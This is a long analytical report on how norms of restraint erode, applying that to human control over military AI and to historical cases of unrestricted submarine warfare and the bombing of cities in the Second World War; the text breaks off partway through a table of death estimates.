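# How limits on military AI erode step by step without a clear warning event

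## What a limit in war is, and how to tell that it is eroding

Armies at war usually don't do everything their weapons allow. Treaties and custom set these limits, and several broke down during the twentieth century in small steps, each building on the one before. Can a limit disappear this way without anyone deciding to abolish it?

Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that human control over attacks has eroded gradually. For decades, states designed and bought systems that left their operators less room to judge. This practice led to an understanding, which no government set out to create, that a reduced form of control is good enough. Whether Bode is right depends on what counts as a limit and what would count as weakening it.

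A norm of restraint is a shared expectation, written or not, that armed forces will refrain from something they are able to do. An army that does not use a weapon it lacks is not restraining itself. Some norms are legal, ranging from binding treaties to voluntary declarations. Others are what Bode calls social norms, meaning ideas of appropriate conduct that states rarely write down or discuss in public. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that a norm has force mainly because those it binds accept the obligation, and only secondarily because it is enforced, which is why a norm can survive violations.

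### Breach, challenge, reinterpretation and erosion

People often run four different things together when they say that a norm is in trouble.

A breach is an act that the norm forbids, but it need not weaken the norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that American torture might even strengthen the ban if the United States claims an exception or other states condemn it. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, traces how this worked in practice. European human rights bodies found Greece and Britain in violation in the 1960s and 1970s, and the definition of torture they developed went into the UN convention of 1984. Later a UN committee ruled against Israel and the United States, and in 2008 it reaffirmed that the ban is absolute. In each case an institution had to establish the facts and call the conduct a violation. Lesch adds that labelling conduct this way has proved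 difficult for targeted killings and in the debate over autonomous weapons.

An open challenge is a claim that a norm is wrong or no longer binds, while a reinterpretation accepts the norm but disputes what its words cover. Reinterpretation is routine, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, and it often makes the rule more precise. It can also turn into a challenge, as when the dispute over the international whaling ban moved from how the ban applied to whether it was justified at all. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers contested their core claims, but stayed robust when disputes concerned only their application and did not become permanent. The last condition matters most in slow-moving cases, because years of reinterpretation can leave a rule so unclear that nobody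 can recognise a violation, even if no government ever attacked the rule.

A norm erodes when it lastingly loses its influence, which shows in more frequent breaches, weaker criticism and looser wording. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, breaches must become widespread and the parties must stop describing them as breaches, so a single violation, however shocking, is not enough.

Some scholars think that most claims about dying norms are mistaken. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined four norms that others had pronounced dead or dying, among them the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them or that they had become obsolete. In their view, compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength, since norms can outlast long stretches of non-compliance. *How Norms Die*, an article on American torture and assassination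 policy, also describes norms that lie latent and then revive, as the one against torture arguably did when President Obama restored the prohibition in 2009. This is a serious objection to declaring a norm dead, but a weaker one to claiming that it has eroded, because a norm can lose its hold for six years of war, fail to protect people during that time, and recover afterwards. A claim of erosion therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

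### Five signs

*Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (Simmons and Jo, 2019) reports that researchers have converged on three kinds of evidence for judging whether a limit is eroding: the content of the rules, the behavior of states, and the responses of others to violations. It helps to divide the responses into words and consequences, and to add the violator's own account of the act, which makes five signs.

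| Sign | A norm that holds | A norm that erodes |
|---|---|---|
| How often actors breach it | Rarely, or only a few actors do | Often, and across many actors |
| How they justify breaches | They deny the act or plead an exception | They point to earlier breaches, dispute the norm, or see nothing to justify |
| Whether others object | Rivals, neutrals and even allies protest | Protest is faint, selective or absent |
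| What written rules say | The wording stays firm or gains precision | The wording loosens and exceptions multiply |
| What a breach costs | Censure, exclusion, sanctions or prosecution | Little or nothing |

Any one of these signs can mislead. States sign treaties without changing their practice, UN resolutions may reflect compromise more than conviction, and governments sometimes break rules that they sincerely accept. Simmons and Jo agree with earlier work that no fixed amount of state practice marks the point at which a norm is settled, and the same must be true of the point at which it breaks down. They propose asking how varied a norm's supporters are, because if only similar states defend it, the same shock may lead all of them to abandon it. A survey chapter, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), notes that different measures have often led scholars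 to competing conclusions about a norm's strength. It is therefore safest to rely on a reading that several signs support over several years.

Justifications show how one step in the erosion of a limit leads to the next. A precedent is an earlier act or decision that later actors cite, or silently rely on, to justify their own. A government that hides a breach, or defends it as a one-off reprisal, still treats the norm as binding. If its successors defend the same act by saying that everyone does it, they are treating the exception as the starting point for later decisions.

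### How armed forces find, approve and attack a target

Human control over attacks is harder to picture than a ban on gas, because an attack comes at the end of a long chain of decisions. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the chain in NATO doctrine, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Before the chain begins, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets. The commander of the operation turns the political aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and rank possible targets to produce a prioritised list. Planners match each target to a weapon or some other means. Commanders then assign forces, units carry out the attack and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap and repeat. Soldiers also use a shorter sequence, which The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional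 discussion, gives as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Artificial intelligence (AI) can enter at almost any of these points. It can pick out patterns in surveillance data, suggest targets or courses of action, or guide a weapon in its last seconds of flight. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and the new technology first appeared in intelligence branches. So much of the thinking behind an attack can move into software while the bomb and the aircraft stay the same. Ekelhof does not assume that this reduces a commander's control, because better information may increase it. The danger is adopting the tools without examining how they change people's work.

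A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and it proceeds unless they intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to official US categories, with a human in the loop for "semi-autonomous" weapons and on the loop for "operator-supervised" ones.

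The categories can be hard to tell apart in use. Under Pentagon policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. The same weapon can also change category depending on how it is operated. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. A change in operating procedure could remove that requirement without outsiders seeing a new weapon.

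### Meaningful human control and its rivals

The idea that a person must keep control of weapons developed in UN talks during the 2010s. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, put autonomous weapons on their agenda, and they later set up a group of governmental experts. The British advocacy group Article 36 wrote a briefing paper on "meaningful human control" for a UN meeting in 2016. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control.

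In outline, the standard requires a person to understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force. The experts' December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what these components could involve, though it uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

Understanding a system requires realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces that people can follow. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by the coalition Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful control. Deciding means that a human assesses the legal obligations and that commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Stopping the weapon requires a way for operators to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself. The system must also be unable to change the main parameters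 of its mission without a human.

Whether a person has enough control over a weapon depends largely on when that person has to decide. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) stresses that an autonomous weapon works from a general target profile, so its user does not choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when and where the weapon will use force. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked states whether control could be indirect and come before the weapon selects its target. If it can, an officer who sets a search area and a time limit may already have exercised enough control, but otherwise most autonomous weapons fail the standard for human control by definition.

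The main Western military powers use looser wording. American policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2016 US statement described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. The Cove compares the British and NATO versions. A 2024 British military publication calls for "appropriate human oversight", although wider British policy refers to meaningful human control, achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In all of these, the word "appropriate" lets a commander adapt to a missile that arrives in seconds, but it also lets practice change a great deal before anyone can say that it has broken the policy.

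### Whether there is a norm to erode

The laws of war contain no explicit rule that a human must control each attack. They require the attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, therefore treat meaningful human control as a new and potentially revolutionary requirement. They find some support for it in the general principles of the laws of war and more in human rights law. The law allows soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and they think this freedom to hold fire helps keep war humane. Their argument for human control would therefore apply even if machines made no mistakes. Bode thinks the requirement already has a firmer basis, because it is implicit in the law on accountability and supported by a series of political commitments, but concedes that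 nobody has settled how much control is enough.

Governments are divided too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair moved the draft clause on human judgement and control from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That fits the view that the duty would be new. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and the United States favoured voluntary norms, while most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

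The drafts have also loosened in places. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited using systems that operate without context-appropriate human control. The December 2025 version has no such prohibition, only a statement that control is needed and that states "should ensure" it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to this gap and to the loss of a line asking that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". These changes do not by themselves show erosion, because negotiators who need everyone's consent trim their texts, and the drafts were never binding. One could also object that human control was never a settled norm, in which case looser practice would show that a norm failed to form. Testing that objection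 requires evidence from the cases.

Human control is also harder to observe than the older limits. Outsiders can learn that a merchant ship has been torpedoed, but an officer who studies a target for an hour leaves much the same record as one who approves it at a glance. For AI, a count of breaches will therefore be less informative than the other four signs. Erosion is also easy to miss when people judge each change against the latest practice instead of the original limit, a habit known as the shifting baseline. This report therefore assesses every case that follows by the same five signs: how often actors crossed the limit as it stood at the start, how they justified it, who objected, what happened to the written rules, and what consequences the breach had.

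## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914 to 1941

When the First World War began, old and widely accepted rules limited what navies could do to merchant ships. Under these prize rules, or cruiser rules, a warship had to order a merchant ship to stop, and could fire only if the ship resisted or kept refusing. Once the ship stopped, a boarding party could search it for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort. Before sinking a ship, the attackers had to get everyone aboard to safety. The rules protected enemy merchant ships as well as neutral ones because their sailors counted as non-combatants. Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking such ships without warning.

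The rules suited large surface ships. A submarine relied mainly on staying hidden for protection, but it had to surface to stop and search a ship, and on the surface it was easy to shell or ram. It also had too few men to sail a captured ship to port and no room for the crew of a sunken one. In *Commerce Raiding* (Elleman and Paine, 2013), the historian Paul Halpern describes what was probably the first sinking of a British merchant ship by a German submarine, or U-boat. On 20 October 1914, off Norway, U-17 stopped the small steamer Glitra, gave its crew ten minutes to abandon ship, sank it and towed the lifeboats towards the coast. The commander followed the rules in most respects, but he left the crew at sea in small boats.

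Britain made it more dangerous for German submarine crews to obey the rules by arming merchant ships and sending out Q-ships, which looked like harmless steamers or sailing vessels but carried hidden guns. On 24 July 1915 one of them, a converted collier, sank U-36, which had just stopped and boarded a Danish ship. German officers could now argue that following the rules would get their crews killed.

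### From the war zone to the Sussex pledge

Each side justified its new measures by citing the other's actions. On 8 October 1914 Hermann Bauer, who commanded the U-boats in the North Sea, proposed attacking merchant ships in reply to a British minefield that he considered illegal. Britain was also cutting off Germany's trade with a naval blockade, and in November it declared the whole North Sea a war zone. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, recounts that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz then called for an unrestricted campaign against British trade. The German Health Office attributed 730,000 deaths over the whole war to the blockade, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

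In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around Britain and Ireland. It said its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships there even when they could not ensure the safety of the people aboard. It also warned that they might hit neutral ships by mistake, because it accused British ships of flying neutral flags. The United States, still neutral, replied that it would hold Germany strictly accountable for any loss of American ships or lives. Within days Germany told its submarine commanders to spare ships flying neutral flags unless they clearly identified them as enemy vessels, but promised not to hold the commanders responsible for mistakes. Germany had at most about 25 U-boats for the campaign, and on an average day only six were at sea. From March to May the U-boats sank 115 ships, about 22 of them neutral.

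On 7 May 1915 a U-boat torpedoed the British liner Lusitania, killing about 1,200 people, 128 of them American. President Woodrow Wilson demanded an end to submarine attacks on merchant shipping. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, persuaded the kaiser to forbid attacks on large passenger liners, even enemy ones. On 19 August another U-boat sank the liner Arabic without warning, and two Americans died. Germany then promised Washington, in the Arabic pledge, not to sink liners without warning or without providing for the people aboard, unless the liners resisted or fled. The kaiser also pulled the U-boats out of the waters west of Britain, where the worst incidents had happened, effectively ending the first campaign.

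The restrictions hampered the German navy less than its admirals claimed. After the order about large liners, sinkings dipped for two months and then rose above their earlier level, to 182,772 tons in August. Most of Britain's essential supplies came in freighters, which U-boat commanders preferred to sink with gunfire or explosive charges because their boats carried few torpedoes. German restraint also reflected little conviction. The navy moved boats to the Mediterranean, where they were less likely to kill Americans, and more than nine-tenths of all the tonnage that U-boats sank in November 1915 went down there.

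The navy gradually regained its freedom in northern waters. In mid-November 1915 the U-boats based in Flanders were allowed to sink enemy freighters without warning between Dunkirk and Le Havre. This permission was extended in January 1916 to armed enemy freighters throughout the war zone, and in March to all enemy freighters there. Each order went only a little further than the last, and none openly revoked the promise about liners.

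This expansion stopped after 24 March, when a U-boat torpedoed the French Channel steamer Sussex, which had Americans aboard. Germany denied responsibility, but torpedo fragments disproved the denial. In April Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations, and on 24 April the navy ordered its U-boats in northern waters back to the prize rules. Germany confirmed the change on 4 May in a note known as the Sussex pledge, which extended the protection from liners to merchant ships in general.

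For a time the pledge worked. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German fleet, recalled his U-boats in protest, but in October the navy resumed its campaign under the prize rules, reserving only the right to sink armed merchant ships without warning. In the last months of 1916, U-boats torpedoed only about 20 percent of the ships they destroyed without warning. That October, U-53 sank several ships within sight of the American coast. It let passengers and crews leave first and nobody died, according to The Strategist's *100 years after the Great War arrived on America's doorstep* (2016).

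### Why the restored limit failed in 1917

The Sussex pledge lasted nine months. Germany had reserved the right to reconsider it if the United States did not get Britain to respect the laws of war at sea. Wilson rejected that condition, and Britain kept up its blockade. The larger weakness was that Germany's leaders had kept the pledge because they feared war with the United States, and by the end of 1916 they feared it less.

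Scheer had told the kaiser in July that even the most successful sea battle could not force Britain to make peace. The number of U-boats was growing and would reach 105 by February 1917. On 22 December the chief of the Admiralty Staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, argued in a memorandum that unrestricted attacks would sink 600,000 tons a month and make Britain seek peace within five months, before American troops could make a difference. Holtzendorff had taken the post in 1915 as an opponent of Tirpitz, but had since changed sides. Paul von Hindenburg, the powerful head of the army, now supported the plan too. Germany's leaders approved it on 9 January 1917, and the attacks began on 1 February.

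The United States declared war on 6 April. That month shipping losses reached 860,334 tons, up from 328,391 in January, and for a while Holtzendorff's forecast looked right. Then Britain gradually introduced convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing under naval escort, and losses fell. The limit on submarine attacks had ended with a large, open decision by the German government, which thought it could win before the punishment arrived. Germany had taken smaller steps in the winter of 1915–16, but American pressure had reversed them.

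### The London rules and Germany's second retreat from them

After the war, governments tried to put the limit into a treaty. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. American advisers favoured keeping them, but predicted that the public would bring down any US administration that tried to use them without limits. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, the treaty drafted at the conference would have allowed anyone who broke the prize rules to be tried as if for piracy, even if they had acted on orders. It never took effect because France refused to ratify it. During the drafting, the head of the Italian delegation asked for a definition of a merchant ship. Elihu Root, the American who had proposed the rules, answered that everyone already understood the term and that a definition would only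 confuse it.

Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 revived the rules without the piracy clause. When the rest of that treaty was about to expire, governments repeated the article word for word in the London Protocol of 6 November 1936 and invited all other states to join. The Protocol held submarines to the same law as surface ships. Neither could sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near. By July 1938, 11 states had signed and 37 more had joined, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1938). Germany was one of them. The written limit was now firmer and more precise than in 1914.

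Germany began the Second World War with the London limits in its prize regulations, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* notes, but abandoned them in less than a year.

| Date | What Germany ordered or announced |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 17 October 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
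| 24 November 1939 | Neutral ships can no longer count on safety near Britain and France |
| 1–6 January 1940 | Attack Greek ships around Britain, and ships of any nationality in the Bristol Channel and part of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany could blame mines, sparing American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |
| 17 August 1940 | "Total blockade" of Britain, with any ship nearby liable to attack |

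Germany issued the October order on the assumption that British merchant ships would resist, and it had reason to think so. Britain was arming the ships and having them report submarine positions by radio, and on 1 October it announced that they had orders to ram U-boats if possible. Under the Protocol, a ship that actively resisted a search lost its protection, and Germany stretched this exception to cover every ship that might resist. The January order about mines had no such basis. The navy chose waters where it could hide its responsibility, which showed that it still expected neutral governments to object.

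### How American officers prepared the order of December 1941

The United States had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, and its navy instead trained submarine crews to scout for the fleet and attack enemy warships. Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine Sealion in 1941, believed that an enemy could treat crews who broke the London rules as pirates.

Joel Holwitt, a US naval officer and historian, traces the change of policy in *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) and in a chapter for Elleman and Paine. In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, wrote a strategy memorandum, known as Plan Dog, that proposed defeating Germany first and meanwhile weakening Japan through an economic blockade. The navy had too few surface ships to enforce a blockade, so it would have to use submarines, which could not stay hidden if they followed the prize rules. Stark's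 plan therefore depended on unrestricted warfare without openly proposing it.

The navy's next war plan allowed commanders to set up "strategical areas", zones closed to merchant ships to protect the fleet. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, saw an opportunity in these zones and wrote to Stark that raids on Japanese shipping could achieve a great deal if submarines were free to wage "unrestricted" war. Stark answered that the legal problem was unlikely to come up, because the Japanese navy would probably control all the shipping within Hart's reach.

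In a March 1941 memorandum, the Naval War College recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan. The General Board, which advised the navy's leaders, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report. Wisecup (2010), in a review of Holwitt's book, adds that Stark knew the State Department would never consent and chose not to ask before the war. During 1941, Stark changed the policy by redefining an existing term, "strategical areas", to mean zones for unrestricted attack.

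In late November Stark told Hart to expect authority to wage unrestricted warfare if war broke out. The order came at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the Cynthia Olson, within minutes of that attack, but Holwitt thinks Washington probably did not know this yet and that the order was not a reprisal. He finds that naval officers made the decision almost entirely without civilian leaders. Wisecup likewise knows of no document showing that the president took part.

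In Holwitt's account, German practice made unrestricted warfare seem permissible, but the strategic situation made it necessary, and the United States would have adopted it sooner or later anyway. The German example may therefore explain why so few officers objected to Stark's order better than it explains why he gave it.

The navy set no new limit to replace the old one. Slade Cutter, a submarine commander, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days in 1943, leaving no survivors. When he afterwards asked Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood what the policy was, Lockwood told him, "let your conscience be your guide." The navy never censured another commander, Dudley Morton, who in January 1943 had ordered his crew to fire on survivors of the transport Buyo Maru, reasoning that soldiers who reached land would fight again. Many of the people in the water were Indian prisoners of war. The torpedoing,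 the gunfire, drowning and fighting among the survivors killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese.

### The Dönitz judgment and the written rule

In 1946 the international tribunal at Nuremberg judged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's U-boats and later its whole navy. The judges declined to convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the 1936 Protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering U-boats not to rescue survivors. They reasoned that the governments that wrote the Protocol had known about the zones of the First World War and had made no exception for them. They also held that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass.

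The tribunal upheld the rule, but it did not base any of Dönitz's ten-year sentence on these violations, because the victors had broken the rule too. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

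Mallison and Mallison think the judges misread the rule. The lawyers who drafted the 1930 text had recorded that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship taking part in hostilities. From 1940 Britain denied port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to ships without a British warrant, which drew most neutral shipping into its war effort. On this reading, navies on both sides mostly attacked ships that had already lost their protection. Robert Tucker, a scholar they criticise, judged that the navies had fallen far below the Protocol's standard.

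The American evidence mostly supports Tucker. Stark made a version of the Mallisons' argument to Hart but avoided making it to the State Department. His order did not distinguish between ships that served the Japanese war effort and those that did not. In April 1944, after ignoring Article 22 for more than two years, the navy also reissued its legal instructions with the article still in them.

The Protocol remains in force, with 53 parties, according to the legal database lagen.nu. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement of the law of naval war, keeps the rule but permits attacks on enemy merchant ships in some circumstances, including when they sail in a convoy, have weapons that could damage a warship, or carry military materials. This supports Percy and Sandholtz's view that the norm changed instead of dying, although the exceptions would cover much of the shipping in a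 major war. Holwitt doubts that the commander of a nuclear submarine would ever surface to search the remaining ships.

### The five signs

| Sign | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| How often actors breached the limit | Rose and fell with American pressure, then became German policy in 1917 | Became the policy of Germany, Japan and the United States |
| How they justified it | As a reprisal for British conduct, or by denying it | Germany expected resistance or blamed mines; US officers cited strategic need |
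| Whether others objected | Strong protests from the United States and the Netherlands | Little pressure after 1941, when no major naval power was still neutral |
| What written rules required | The prize rules, which Germany promised to obey in 1916 | The same rules, in a treaty that is still in force |
| What a breach cost | War with the United States | No penalty for American officers, and no extra punishment for Dönitz |

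Four of the signs point to erosion by the end of 1941. The written rule indicates the opposite, and anyone relying on it would have thought the limit stronger in 1938 than ever before. Both collapses involved deliberate orders to break the limit, but no government decided to abolish it, and Stark's change of meaning took place in war plans that the public could not read. The protection of merchant ships had depended on a strong neutral country willing to punish violations. The United States had been that country in 1916, and no other country could replace it in 1941.

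## The bombing of cities, 1937 to 1945

No rules for aircraft were as firm as the old and widely accepted ones that submarines broke. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns, but it was unclear which cities counted as defended once bombers could fly over the front. In the winter of 1922–23, lawyers from six countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, tried to settle the matter. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also covered air warfare, prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Aircraft could attack only military objectives, such as troops, depots, important arms factories and transport lines used for military purposes. If a crew could not bomb such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, it could not attack. The draft was looser near the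 fighting on land, where an air force could bomb a town if it had good reason to think that enough troops were concentrated there.

The draft never became law. In Hansard (1930), a British minister explains that the powers concerned could not agree on it. A disarmament conference in 1932 also failed to abolish bombing from the air.

Some airmen rejected the principle of sparing civilians. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *The most humane of all weapons*, analysed moral arguments about air power in the New York Times and law journals of the 1920s and early 1930s, and found two camps of nearly equal size. One held that bombers must spare civilians, while the other, whose best-known American member was General Billy Mitchell, held that terrorising civilians would save lives by shortening or deterring wars. European powers had also bombed people in their colonies, so any limit that existed did not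 protect everyone.

### Guernica and the promises of 1939

On 26 April 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, German and Italian aircraft fighting for General Franco destroyed the centre of Guernica, a Basque town of about 7,000 people. George Steer of the London Times reported that the town was not a military objective and that the raiders had meant to demoralise civilians. Newspapers around the world carried the story. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *The news*, 80 percent of the articles American newspapers ran about it the next day were on the front page. Franco denied that any of his planes had flown.

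Historians still disagree about the purpose of the raid on Guernica. HistoryNet argues that the town was a legitimate target because its bridge and crossroads lay on the retreat route of more than 20 Basque battalions. University of Nevada, Reno's *Material destruction and death toll* calls the raid terror bombing and notes that the bridge and the arms factories survived. According to HistoryNet, smoke from the first bombs hid the bridge, so later crews aimed into the smoke. If so, the Germans treated a whole town centre as part of a military target because they could not hit the target itself. Other air forces later did the same on a far larger scale.

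The outcry showed that many people believed in a limit, but its main effect as a warning was to make governments fear German bombers. In HistoryNet's view, this fear made Britain and France more willing to give in to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. A third of Paris's residents left the city during that crisis.

In September 1938 the League of Nations adopted three principles: intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, targets had to be identifiable military objectives, and crews must not hit nearby civilians through negligence. The League also wanted to publish the findings of a British committee investigating raids in Spain. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* had said the proposals were of little more than "melancholy academic interest", since they would work only if governments trusted each other to obey them. In March 1939 the British government was still considering how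 to put them into practice (Hansard, 1939).

When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, Roosevelt (1939) asked every government involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided that its opponents did the same. All the main powers accepted. The British Embassy (1939) in Washington replied that Britain would limit its bombing to "strictly military objectives" as long as its opponents did too. Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, passed on a French promise that reserved the right to respond if the enemy broke the rules. In a reply that the British foreign secretary read out in Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *War and civilians german declarations*, Hitler endorsed the appeal "unconditionally" but then made the enemy's restraint a "self-evident prerequisite".

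These promises were clear, public and nearly identical. They also let each government decide when the other side's actions had freed it from its promise.

### From Warsaw to the Blitz

A minister told Parliament that German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the war (Hansard, 1943). The heaviest raid came on 25 September, after the German army had surrounded the city. Germany argued that Warsaw was a defended fortress, and even the draft rules of 1923 allowed some bombing of towns near the front. Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, wrote that he was "deeply shocked". The United States did not threaten Germany with a penalty, although it had done so after the sinking of the *Sussex*.

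In the west the promises held for eight months. The British Government told its commanders to attack only military targets "in the narrowest sense" and, as far as possible, only where no civilians would die. Wrage notes in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that the British even refrained from bombing German warships in dry dock. Principle and self-interest both favoured restraint. Britain did not want to lose American sympathy, and Hitler hoped that the threat of bombing would bring Britain to negotiate.

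On 14 May 1940 German bombers burned down the centre of Rotterdam while Dutch officers were negotiating the city's surrender. A signal calling off the attack reached only some of the crews. Germany again justified the raid as support for troops attacking a defended city. The next day the British cabinet let its bombers attack targets east of the Rhine, and that night 99 aircraft set out for oil plants, steelworks and railways, mostly in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. The historian Richard Overy thinks the desperate battle in France influenced the cabinet's decision more than Rotterdam did, though British leaders could cite Rotterdam as a justification. The targets were still industrial, but crews flying at night often missed them and hit houses.

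On the night of 24 August 1940, German crews, probably off course, dropped bombs on central London. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night, and more raids followed. On 4 September Hitler promised to wipe out British cities in return, and three days later Germany began the Blitz, its bombing campaign against London and other British cities. The German air force had already wanted to attack London, so retaliation explains the campaign's timing and public justification better than it explains the campaign as a whole.

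After a German raid devastated Coventry in November 1940, the British cabinet approved a reprisal. On 16 December British bombers attacked Mannheim with orders to aim at the centre of the town. By then each side had bombed cities and described its raids as a reply to the other's.

### The Butt Report and the directive of February 1942

British bombers flew mostly by night because German fighters shot down too many of them by day. Crews reported good results. In August 1941 the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt checked these claims against more than 600 photographs taken from the bombers in June and July. He counted an aircraft as reaching its target if it came within five miles of it, an area of over 75 square miles. As Wrage recounts, only one in three of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked met even this standard. Over the Ruhr, with its industrial haze and strong defences,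 the figure was one in ten.

The government chose a larger target instead of stopping, although the draft rules of 1923 required air forces to stop when crews could not avoid indiscriminate bombing. On 14 February 1942 it directed Bomber Command, the British bomber force, to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. The next day Charles Portal, the head of the air force, added a note to make sure that the aiming points would be built-up areas and not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then calculated how many Germans the bombers could make homeless.

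A directive of July 1941, issued a month before Butt finished his report, had already named civilian morale as a target alongside the railways. The report contributed to this change by ending the belief that Britain had a working alternative.

In late July 1943 British bombers set off a firestorm in Hamburg, in which most of the victims suffocated or burned. The attack was vastly different from the first Ruhr raids, but Britain had reached it through a series of smaller steps. Successive orders told crews to bomb industry at night, then to bomb one town centre as a reprisal, then added morale to the list of targets, and finally put morale first.

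### American bombing, Dresden and Tokyo

The United States entered the war with the opposite doctrine. In the 1930s instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that bombers could paralyse an enemy by destroying a few vital points, such as power grids and oil plants. A new long-range bomber, the B-17, and the Norden bombsight made this look feasible. Goddard and Larkin argue that officers who had wanted an independent role for air power settled on the doctrine first, then adopted their critics' language about sparing civilians because it now suited their plans. One of them, Harold George, testified in 1934 that industrial targets were better because attacking them was more effective, not because bombing civilians "might violate some precept of humanity".

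The Americans nevertheless acted on this commitment, flying bombers over Germany in daylight despite heavy losses. In a raid on Schweinfurt, German defences shot down or damaged 198 of 291 aircraft. Commanders resisted British requests to join in attacks on city centres, partly because they feared for their service's reputation. One of them, Ira Eaker, wrote in early 1945 that history should never convict them of throwing the bomber "at the man on the street".

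Their methods still became less and less precise. Most bombs missed, and one officer calculated in 1941 that it would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs to hit a set of canal locks nine times. In cloudy weather crews aimed by radar, which could pick out only large targets such as railway yards, and these were often next to crowded districts. Goddard and Larkin point out that American commanders regarded this as precision bombing because they were still aiming at military targets.

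In February 1945 British bombers burned the centre of Dresden at night, and American bombers aimed at its railway yards the next day. The Allies said they were disrupting German transport behind the eastern front. High winds and cloud had spoiled American daylight raids on Japan, so on the night of 9 March General Curtis LeMay sent nearly 300 bombers over Tokyo at low altitude with incendiary bombs. The air force justified the raid by pointing to the workshops scattered among the wooden houses.

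Estimates of the dead vary widely, and the earliest are often the least reliable.

| Attack | Estimated deaths | Why the estimates differ |
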